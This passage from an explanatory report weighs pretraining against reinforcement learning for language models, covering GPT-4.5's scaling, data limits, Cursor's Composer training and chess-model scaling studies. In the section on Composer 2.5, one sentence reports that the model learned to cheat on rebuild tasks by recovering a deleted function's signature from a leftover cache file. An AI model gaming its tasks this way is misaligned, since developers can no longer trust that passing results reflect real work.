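- Other reports described 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for about 90 days at 33% efficiency, which comes to 2.0 × 10^25.
- GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a hundredfold step from there gives 3 × 10^25.

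Chow settled on 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and therefore 2.5 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, the Llama 3 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters used 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By these estimates, GPT-4 falls within the Llama 3 range, and GPT-4.5 used 6.6 times as much compute as the largest Llama 3 model, a difference of about 0.8 orders of magnitude.

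As an invented example, suppose the 405-billion-parameter model scores 50% on a test and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The trend then predicts 58% for GPT-4.5. A score of 60% would put it on or slightly above the trend, while 52% would suggest that gains from compute may be slowing. Chow found GPT-4.5 "on track with, if not beating" the trends across his benchmarks. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), one of his collaborators was more cautious, placing the model slightly above the trend on some tests and slightly below it on others.

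Chow checked the result by starting from GPT-4's actual score and adding the gain the line predicts for the step up to GPT-4.5. He assumed that training methods became four times more efficient each year, or 16 times over the two years between the models. Combined with the tenfold increase in compute, that made the effective step 160 times. This check gave very similar predictions.

The result depends heavily on a compute figure that OpenAI has not published. With the invented scores, the prediction varies from 55% to 62% across the range of Epoch AI's hardware estimate, so the same model could fall above or below the trend.

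The Llama 3 models are also an imperfect guide to GPT-4.5. Dividing Epoch AI's compute figures by six times the parameter count gives about 15 trillion training tokens for each of the three models. Meta therefore increased model size but kept the amount of training text nearly constant. OpenAI probably increased both, and Interconnects guessed a fivefold increase in parameters and a doubling of data.

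The most serious weakness is that the line comes from Meta's models and the point from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have had better data and post-training than Meta, which would lift all its models above Meta's line. An OpenAI model could then land on that line even if OpenAI's own returns to compute had fallen. A reader commented under Chow's article that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks, which makes pretraining very hard to judge without access to the base models.

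Epoch AI's estimates suggest instead that GPT-4.5 may have fallen below the trend. For models with undisclosed compute, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute on each benchmark, using models at least as efficient as Llama 3, and then infers a model's compute from its scores. This gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. If the true figure was 2.5 × 10^26, GPT-4.5 performed like an efficient model with about a quarter of its compute. But the method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range for that error runs up to a factor of five, so a fourfold gap could be noise.

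Chow's exercise therefore refutes the claim that GPT-4.5 obviously broke the scaling laws. It can't rule out a moderate fall in returns.

### The supply of text

Pretraining could also run into the limit that Sutskever described, the finite supply of human text. OpenAI researchers named a shortage of high-quality data as one reason for Orion's slow progress, according to The Decoder, and the company set up a Foundations Team to respond. Slashdot quoted the Journal as saying, "There may not be enough data in the world to make it smart enough."

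Under the Chinchilla rule, a tenfold increase over GPT-4's compute would raise its reported 13 trillion training tokens to about 41 trillion, and a hundredfold increase to 130 trillion. The commenter on the forum essay estimated that a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would ideally use about 100 trillion tokens, or 120 for each of about 830 billion active parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

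A member of OpenAI's team said in the talk that the company had been largely short of compute until GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 onwards it was "much more data bound" for some aspects of the data. This is stronger evidence than the anonymous reports because the speaker had worked on the run. A developer that runs short of data gets less from extra compute than the scaling laws predict, because the laws assume there is enough text to match the compute.

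Developers have several partial remedies:

- **Synthetic data.** OpenAI trained Orion partly on text that GPT-4 and o1 had generated. An employee told The Information that the new model might then come to resemble the older ones in certain respects. Synthetic text is most useful where a program can check it, as in mathematics and code.
- **Repetition.** A developer can train on the same text several times. A few passes seem to cost little compared with new text of the same quality, but the benefit shrinks with each further pass.
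- **Other data.** OpenAI also used proprietary data from partners and datasets that it built itself. Images, audio and video are plentiful, though it is less clear how much they improve a model's reasoning in text.
- **Learning more from each token.** The GPT-4.5 team expected to collect improvements in data efficiency of "10% here, 20% there", as the field had long done with compute.

The last of these matters most for whether new scale-ups remain necessary, because it would let base models keep improving on a finite supply of text. The team member who predicted these gains also thought it foolish to predict without a reason that progress would stall, though OpenAI had a commercial interest in that optimism.

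### Failures in very large runs

A large run can also disappoint because something in it breaks. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, collected examples from a conversation with an unnamed person in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*.

One kind of failure occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a group of weights (an "expert"). If each token goes to the expert that scores highest for it, some experts get far too many tokens. If each expert instead takes its highest-scoring tokens, the work is balanced, but a token's expert can then depend on later words in the text, so during training the model learns from information it won't have when it writes one word at a time. Patel repeats a rumour that this is why Meta's Llama 4 disappointed.

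Another kind of bug comes from rounding. Computers store half-precision numbers in 16 bits, and the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the numbers grow. Above 2,048 the values are two apart, so a running total that increases by 1 at a time stops growing at 2,048. The same error can occur in training, which adds up enormous numbers of small corrections to the weights. Patel was told that a bug of this type slowed GPT-4's original run.

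OpenAI had to split GPT-4.5's training run across several clusters of chips because it was too large for one, and the new hardware failed often in the early months. The team also traced several seemingly unrelated faults to one rare bug in a summation function in PyTorch, the software library it used. At one point the projected finish was two years away. The team fixed many of these problems during the run, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of them affected the finished model.

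A run spoiled by a bug provides no evidence about the scaling laws, and the developer can fix the bug and try again. Failures would support the pessimists only if they grew more frequent or more costly with scale. Patel's source expected new kinds of failure at each new size, which would make every scale-up riskier than the scaling laws suggest. OpenAI's experience is mixed on this point, since the team also said that its improved systems had made retraining a GPT-4-sized model much easier.

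### What follows from the episode

GPT-4.5 is strong evidence about the cost of scaling up pretraining. In early 2025, a developer could gain more by applying RL to a smaller model than by pretraining one ten times larger, and OpenAI acted on this when it built GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI also could not serve GPT-4.5 at a price that many customers would pay.

The evidence on returns to pretraining is much weaker. At launch, OpenAI did not report GPT-4.5's pretraining loss, which is the direct measure, and benchmark scores mix the effects of pretraining with those of everything that came after it. A team member said that test loss had followed a predictable law and that "the few extra bits" of improvement had given the model better common sense and a better grasp of nuance. He was describing his own project, but the reviews do not contradict his account, because common sense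 and nuance are hard to benchmark.

Chow predicted from the episode that developers would return to larger base models for economic reasons, because RL improves one domain at a time and long reasoning makes every answer more expensive, while a stronger base model helps across all domains and may need fewer tokens per answer. OpenAI never released GPT-4.5 with reasoning, so the model could not be used to test this prediction.

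## Why did developers move compute to reinforcement learning on smaller models?

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Transformer estimated that repeating the hundredfold increase in compute between earlier GPT generations would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. In September, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers were uncertain. GPT-5 nevertheless outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI's explanation is the best economic case for the substitution view, and it depends on how little compute developers were using for RL when reasoning models first appeared.

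### What RL bought in 2024 and 2025

Around September 2024, researchers developed reasoning methods that let developers use far more compute in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It illustrates the earlier split between the two by supposing that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With that budget, tripling post-training would add $4 million, while tripling pretraining would add $400 million. A developer who wanted a better model quickly therefore had little reason to pretrain a larger one.

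The new methods could also reach the same performance for less money. In the same illustration, $2 million of reasoning training makes a $20 million base model as good as the $200 million one, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. These are round numbers, and Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 had actually cost more.

The tenfold saving matches the result of Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg. Because benchmark scores rise fairly regularly with pretraining compute, they could estimate how much more of it GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was on the order of ten times on GPQA, on the competition mathematics problems in MATH, and on a mock version of the AIME. These benchmarks consist of mathematics and science questions with definite answers, close to what reasoning models practise on. The saving is probably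 smaller on other kinds of tasks, since GPT-4.5 kept its lead over o3-mini on multilingual exam questions and paid freelance programming tasks.

OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training as GPT-5. But Epoch AI argues that RL needs a lot of testing, and that each test takes longer and costs more on a larger model. RL also needs high-quality practice tasks, which take time to design. OpenAI had little time, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A new pretraining run as long as GPT-4.5's could have taken all 161 days between the launches of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, before any RL began. So OpenAI did as much RL as it could on a smaller base model.

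The saving applies only to the final training run. Using projections from The Information, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It thought GPT-5 had probably taken more compute to develop overall than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI was unsure how much the lower cost of serving a smaller model mattered to OpenAI, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a small one on its outputs.

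Most of these reasons were temporary. OpenAI was about to receive many more chips, and its researchers would learn to run RL on larger models. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### How quickly the discount disappears

Scaling up RL initially added little to total training compute because RL started as a tiny share of it. If s is the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute, using ten times as much RL compute multiplies the total by (1 + 10s) / (1 + s).

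| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 4.0 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

A developer that uses 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining can scale RL tenfold with 9% more total compute. The next tenfold increase brings RL level with pretraining and nearly doubles total compute, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it goes from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months.

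Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers could at first scale up RL with little effect on the total cost of training because RL used so little compute. He supposes that OpenAI's o1 took 1.01 times the compute of its base model and that o3, with ten times as much RL, took 1.1 times. By November 2025, he estimated, developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He thought that xAI had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining with Grok 4, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to doing the same.

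### Composer: heavy RL on a borrowed base

The largest developers keep their split between pretraining and RL secret, but Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, has published a good deal about its own split. Until mid-2026, Cursor's Composer models were the clearest public example of a developer putting most of its effort into RL on another developer's base model. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 (Engadget, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*) and renamed the tool Grok Build that November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

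For Composer 1.5, in February 2026, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. Post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). If the two amounts were roughly equal, RL for Composer 1 had used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, and the twentyfold increase not quite doubled the total. Scores on Cursor's internal benchmark kept rising, most of all on the hardest tasks, and Cursor concluded that RL for coding "can be continually scaled with predictable intelligence improvements". Cursor was judging its own product on its own benchmark, but it did directly report that gains continued after post-training compute passed pretraining compute.

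A month later, Cursor went back to improving the base model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared candidate models and chose Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Before any RL, Cursor continued pretraining the model on data that was mostly code. It then ran RL in a copy of its own product, where the model could search a codebase, edit files and run commands.

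Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from Cursor's own engineering work. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that this is a 37% improvement over Composer 1.5, which implies an earlier score of about 45. The two models differed in their base model, extra pretraining and RL, so the improvement doesn't show how much each contributed.

Cursor ran a smaller experiment to separate them. It continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family for three different lengths of time, then gave each version the same RL for the same number of steps. Versions with lower loss on Cursor's code after pretraining earned higher reward after RL. This is weak evidence about frontier models, because it comes from three versions of one small model, tested on the subject of their extra pretraining. But it is a reason to doubt that Cursor's experience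 supports the strict form of the substitution view, since improving the base model still helped.

The report also addresses the complaint that RL only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. If so, average scores should rise while best-of-K scores, which count only the best of K attempts, stay flat. Both rose throughout Composer 2's training, and Cursor inferred that the model was reaching solutions it had not reached before. But greater consistency alone can also raise best-of-K scores, which weakens the inference. If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 10% to 50%, its chance of at least one success in four attempts rises from 34% to 94%, even though it could already solve the problem.

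Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, on the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor attributes 85% of the model's total compute to "additional training and RL", which includes the continued pretraining, so Moonshot's earlier work accounts for about 15%. The model ranked third on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, at a list price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Cursor had never released a model pretrained from scratch, but Composer 2.5 came close to the best in the world at one valuable skill, coding.

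Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes what heavy RL requires besides compute. The model began to solve most of its training problems and had less to learn from them, so Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The model also learned to cheat, in one case by working out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

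Cursor had not paid to pretrain Kimi K2.5, so its example applies less well to developers like OpenAI and Google, which must pay for both pretraining and RL. A developer that gets its base for free has good reason to spend on RL, however large the RL share becomes. In the post that announced Composer 2.5, Cursor also said it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, using ten times more total compute. By the formula above, ten times more additional training on the old base would have raised Composer 2.5's total by about 8.6 times, but Cursor chose a bigger base instead.

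Cursor still plans to build smaller models. Grok 4.5, the first model the two companies built together, came out in July 2026, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* promises more models of Composer's size. Cursor also wanted the larger model to work well outside software, so its choice of a larger model does not show that RL on the old base had stopped producing gains in coding.

### How much a model can learn from one attempt

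In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord gives a separate argument, based on information, for why RL should be a poor replacement for pretraining.

Pretraining gives the model the correct next token after every prediction. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of the run, because a partly trained model can already predict much of the text. He checks this against GPT-4's size. A trillion parameters can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, or about 3 bits for each of the roughly 10^13 tokens the model trained on.

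In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model generates a whole attempt and then learns only whether it succeeded. That result carries at most one bit of information, when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the result carries about 0.47 bits, and at 99% about 0.08. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a typical AIME problem, so it gained less than 0.0001 bits per token. For longer tasks, such as those METR uses to measure how long a task AI systems can complete, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million output tokens, which yields less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the shift to RL cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

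Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit can raise them. He also notes that a bit about the outcome of a task users care about is more useful than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He suspects that, because of RL's low information rate, models will improve greatly on the tasks they practise and little elsewhere.

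The 5.3 million rollouts in DeepSeek's run, at about one bit each, could have given the model about two-thirds of a megabyte of information. That leaves very little room for new mathematics, yet the model's pass@1 on the AIME rose about fivefold. Most likely, the base model already had most of the necessary knowledge and RL taught it when to use that knowledge. If so, RL can be very efficient while the base model has unused knowledge, and the small amount of information per rollout becomes a serious objection only when the model needs to learn something the base model does not contain.

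Developers are also finding ways for models to learn more from each attempt. Cursor ran into the problem Ord describes when Composer's rollouts grew to hundreds of thousands of tokens, because a single reward at the end gave almost no information about which step had gone wrong. For Composer 2.5, it added written feedback at the point of the mistake. For example, if the model tries to use a tool that does not exist, the training system inserts a reminder listing the available tools and records how the reminder changes the model's next-token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the reminder, so the model learns from a whole set of probabilities at that step as well as from the final result. Cursor used the method for behaviour such as tool use, coding style and communication, and has not reported how much it improved problem-solving.

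### How fast the returns to RL fall

Ord's other argument uses two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1. They showed the model's AIME score rising with RL compute and with inference compute, which the model uses to answer questions. Increasing inference compute about 100-fold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Increasing RL compute about 100-fold raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much per tenfold increase. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later OpenAI chart, which ran from o1's training through o3's, showed a similar rate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

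To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses an older estimate that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching one GPT generation takes a millionfold increase in RL compute. For a developer at Grok 4's scale, he calculates, that would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five more data centres of the same size. He expected RL to provide perhaps one or two more jumps after GPT-5, after which it would no longer be cheap to scale.

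Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) challenges the 10,000-fold figure. Ord estimated slopes from a few points on charts whose scales OpenAI had mostly removed, and RL methods have improved since. In one study of RL scaling, a better recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, though at far smaller scales than o1's. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the total. Epoch AI adds that much of the effort since o3 has gone into new domains, so the curve for mathematics may be a poor guide to the value of RL as a whole.

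### Gains with the thinking switched off

Ord also doubts how much RL improves the model itself, rather than letting it think for longer at the user's expense. Reasoning models beat their base models on mathematics and science even with thinking switched off, and Ho and Berg suggested that about half of the total gain remains. But they noted that the answers are still about twice as long as the base model's.

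Ord therefore compared the two at equal length, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assuming that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the hardest MATH problems, RL added 6 percentage points at the base model's length, and longer reasoning added another 28. The gains were 9 and 15 points on GPQA, and 4 and 45 on a mock AIME. RL improved the model's scores at the same length on all three tests, but most of the improvement came from longer reasoning, which multiplied both the tokens and the cost per answer by up to 30.

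This is a good objection to treating RL as a cheap way to make a model smarter, but it doesn't show that the extra gain was independent of RL, because the base model could not make good use of such long reasoning until it was trained with RL. Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's account and adds that RL also lets models finish some long tasks that they could not have finished before with any amount of inference.

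The cost per answer also falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at a higher price per token, so the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten each year because of better chips, shorter reasoning and small models that imitate large ones. It warns that these small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. It also notes that models are getting better at reasoning without writing out steps, a trend that RL does not seem to drive and that may require larger models.

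### What the best split would be

The two sides disagree most sharply about how much RL compute is needed to match a given increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis treated tripling RL compute as at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Ord estimates that tripling pretraining compute is as useful as increasing RL compute 27-fold.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute improves a model by a fixed amount, that the same is true of RL compute, and that the two gains add up. A developer then gets the most from its compute budget by dividing it between the two stages in proportion to these gains. RL's share should be at least half using Epoch AI's rate, or a quarter using Ord's. In late 2024 it was about 1%, so moving compute to RL was right under either estimate.

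In the same calculation, both stages grow in proportion to the budget once RL reaches its best share. Better RL methods would raise that share, but pretraining compute would still grow with the total as long as pretraining adds something. This would change if developers ran out of useful text, because each tenfold increase in pretraining compute would then help less. It would also change for a developer like Cursor that can use someone else's base model.

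## Does a better base model raise what reinforcement learning can achieve?

The calculation of the best split assumed that the gains from pretraining and RL are additive, so that a given amount of RL improves any base model equally. That is doubtful, because during RL a model learns only from its own attempts. If a base model rarely succeeds at a task, there is little for the algorithm to reinforce.

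### Why a stronger base finds rewards sooner

Suppose a task has ten steps and the model earns a reward only if it gets all of them right. A base model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. One that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in nine. With 16 attempts per question, the weaker model has a 1.6% chance of at least one success and the stronger model an 84% chance. The stronger model can learn from most such questions from the start, while the weaker one uses nearly all its compute on attempts that give it nothing to learn from.

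A weak base model may still catch up, because RL on shorter tasks can make each step more reliable, which brings longer tasks within reach. The argument therefore shows that a weaker base improves more slowly at first, but experiments are needed to determine whether it also ends up less capable.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, looked for the point at which a base model becomes good enough for RL. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and ran RL on copies saved along the way until each stopped improving. RL worked surprisingly early. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, a fifth of what the Chinchilla ratio prescribes for a model of this size, RL raised the share of GSM8K school word problems solved at the first attempt from about 2% to about 18%.

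Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, however, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed. This fits the exploration argument, since a weak model's first successes are largely luck. Bansal and colleagues also found that a base model's pass@k (the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts) predicted its pass@k after RL. Generating more rollouts per question did not change the final result, so in their setting extra attempts could not make up for a weak base model.

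### Sharpening or new skills

Cursor used its best-of-K scores to answer the complaint that RL only makes a model more consistent. If the complaint is right, the base model limits what RL can achieve. RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, as an invented example with two problems shows. Before RL, a model solves one problem 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while its average pass@32 falls from 72% to 50%. The model is now much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer problems.

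Yue and colleagues reported this kind of pattern in 2025 as evidence that RL mainly sharpens. According to Shen and colleagues, Yue's group found that base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions once k was large. Yuan and colleagues argued the same year that RL can build new skills, and Sun and colleagues observed both, with sudden breakthroughs on some problems and failure on others. A developer should put more compute into pretraining if RL mostly sharpens, but the case for spending on RL is stronger if it can discover new solutions.

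Bansal and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from supervised fine-tuning, the common step of training the base model on written solutions before RL. When they included this step, RL raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32, as Yue's group would expect. When they ran RL directly on the base model, both rose. They suspect that the fine-tuned model had already learned from solutions to the same questions, so RL had little left to discover.

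This result weakens the claim that RL can only sharpen, but it does not show that RL is the better way to widen a model's abilities. Fine-tuning had also raised pass@32 considerably. When the model had about 23 human-written solutions per question to train on, fine-tuning alone beat RL on both pass@8 and pass@32.

In chess, researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues compared these probabilities before and after RL in language models they had trained to solve chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred.

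Simple sharpening would raise every probability to the same power and rescale the results. In a model of 50 million parameters, this kind of sharpening accounted for only about 17% of the change that RL made across all positions. When the power was allowed to vary, sharpening explained about half of the change in the median position. RL therefore sharpened the model but also changed it in other ways, some of them harmful.

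The dispute is partly about words. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so no solution that RL finds was strictly absent from the base model. If RL raises a correct move from a 1% probability to the most probable choice, OpenAI's Pachocki could describe the move as latent, and Yuan's group could call the change a new skill. The need for scale-ups depends on how improbable a solution can be before an affordable RL run fails to find it. Better pretraining helps by making correct solutions more probable before RL begins.

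### The RL ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* gives a formula for how performance levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a hypothetical model that starts at 25%, with a ceiling of 65%, C_mid of 5,000 GPU-hours and B of 1, would reach 45% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 57% after 20,000 and 63% after 80,000. The first fourfold increase in compute adds 12 points and the second adds 6.

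The researchers tested the formula at Meta on an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an RL run and predicted that the model's score on held-out mathematics problems would level off at 64.5%. When they continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, the score levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same early data predicted an eventual score of 100%. Estimates of a ceiling from a short run therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

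They also applied the recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. It had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. The researchers measured compute in GPU-hours, which accounts for the larger model using more compute per attempt. This is good evidence that a better base can raise the RL ceiling in models of practical size. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining compute, because the two models also differ in design and perhaps in training data.

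The ceiling depends on the RL method as well as on the base model. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% in one version of the recipe. Larger batches and a higher token limit per attempt (32,000 instead of 14,000) also raised it. When an RL run stalls, the cause may therefore be the recipe rather than the base model.

Most of these details mattered less once the researchers had combined their best choices. When they reversed one choice at a time, most of the resulting versions had similar ceilings. The remaining limit probably came from the model and the training problems. The mathematics runs reused about 53,000 questions, so more or harder questions might have raised the ceiling without changing the base model.

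Shen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. They fitted a similar curve to ten RL runs on 20-million-parameter chess models that had received different amounts of pretraining. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved. Models with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings, and a linear fit explained 90% of the variation. These models are tiny, and the researchers could not find the ceilings of larger ones, which they estimated would take about ten times more RL compute per run.

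### A joint law for pretraining and RL

Training dozens of frontier models to see how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact would be far too expensive, so Shen and colleagues built a small version of the whole process using chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games from Lichess, an online chess site. Each move takes four tokens from a vocabulary of 81.

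Supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles came next. For each puzzle, a pretrained chess model generated possible continuations and a chess engine picked the best. The model being trained learned to write out these lines of play before choosing its answer. During RL, it received a reward of 1 if it found every move in a puzzle's solution, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. They fitted the results with the formula given earlier, in which f(L) is the score a base model with loss L reaches at a reference amount of RL compute, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute. In the full law, g depends on the number of parameters and the number of pretraining tokens, T. Kaplan's observation about o3 and GPT-4o, which had almost the same loss, is compatible with such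 a law, because OpenAI could have used far more RL compute without changing L.

Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL compute and −0.99 at 10^20. More RL therefore did not erase the differences between base models. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute also rose with the logarithm of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84). Larger models gained slightly faster too, but the effect of size was about half that of tokens.

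The fitted coefficients show the size of the interaction more clearly. At 10^20 FLOP of RL, f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L). The appendix gives similar fits for smaller amounts of RL compute. Together, the fits imply the following scores on puzzles of intermediate difficulty at three illustrative losses.

| Pretraining loss | 10^18 FLOP of RL | 10^19 FLOP of RL | 10^20 FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
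| 0.55 | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 17% | 20% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 38% | 43% |

A hundredfold increase in RL compute adds about 5 points to the weakest of these base models and 11 to the strongest, so better pretraining increases the gain from RL here.

RL can substitute for pretraining, but only with a very large increase in RL compute. With 10^18 FLOP of RL, a model with a loss of 0.50 is about 16 points behind one with a loss of 0.45. The weaker model gains nearly 4 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute, so it would need more than 10,000 times as much to catch up. By the researchers' scaling law for chess, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 takes about 28 times more pretraining compute. The RL estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and the real curve would probably flatten before that point, making substitution even harder.

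The law's typical error was about 2 percentage points on RL runs left out of the fit. When the researchers left out every run of the largest size, 680 million parameters, the error on those runs rose to nearly 5 points, so the law may not extend reliably to much larger models. The researchers also disclosed a mistake in how their fine-tuning handled long sequences. Correcting it helped small models most, so the published results may overstate the advantage of size.

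### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to give up some pretraining to do more RL. Shen and colleagues searched for the best split using their measurements and the fitted law. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best measured splits rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A model of fixed size gains less and less from extra pretraining as it approaches the lowest loss it can reach, so RL becomes the better use of additional compute.

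The best RL share rose more slowly when model size could grow with the budget. In the fitted law, it rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. If a developer's total budget grew tenfold while its RL share rose from 20% to 28%, its pretraining compute would still grow ninefold. A rising RL share is therefore compatible with very large pretraining scale-ups.

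An example with a total budget of 10^19 FLOP and a model of 200 million parameters shows why the best share lies in this region. Two assumptions are needed about the model's loss. Suppose it would reach 0.50 after 5 × 10^18 FLOP of pretraining, and that unlimited data would bring it down to 0.46. In the researchers' loss law, the part that more data can remove shrinks in proportion to T^−0.68. Ignoring the small cost of fine-tuning, the fitted coefficients then give these scores:

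| RL share of compute | Pretraining loss | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.487 | 19.7% |
| 25% | 0.490 | 20.5% |
| 50% | 0.500 | 19.3% |
| 75% | 0.524 | 15.0% |

Raising the RL share from 10% to 25% multiplies RL compute by 2.5 and barely affects the loss. Going from 50% to 75% multiplies RL compute by only 1.5 and raises the loss much more. The best share in this example is about a quarter, though different assumptions about the loss would change it. The score changes little between 10% and 50%, and Shen's group likewise found that a range of splits did almost equally well. A developer can therefore miss the best split somewhat with little harm, but neglecting pretraining would lower the score a lot.

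These results concern pass@1. RL raised pass@16 sharply at first in the smallest model, but hardly changed it in the larger ones and sometimes lowered it slightly. Additional pretraining often improved pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL. Shen and colleagues attribute this to RL's mixed effects on individual moves, since it helped the models discover some correct moves but also strengthened wrong ones. Pretraining is therefore more valuable than single-attempt comparisons suggest for work such as writing code that must pass tests, where a user can generate many attempts and keep one that succeeds.

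### More parameters or more relevant data

A base model can improve without getting larger. Bansal and colleagues compared two ways of improving their one-billion-parameter model, testing on the competition problems in MATH. They pretrained one version with 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, and another at the original size with 10 billion extra tokens, mostly of mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher than the original before and after RL, but only the model with the extra data gained more from RL than the original did, and it gained substantially more.

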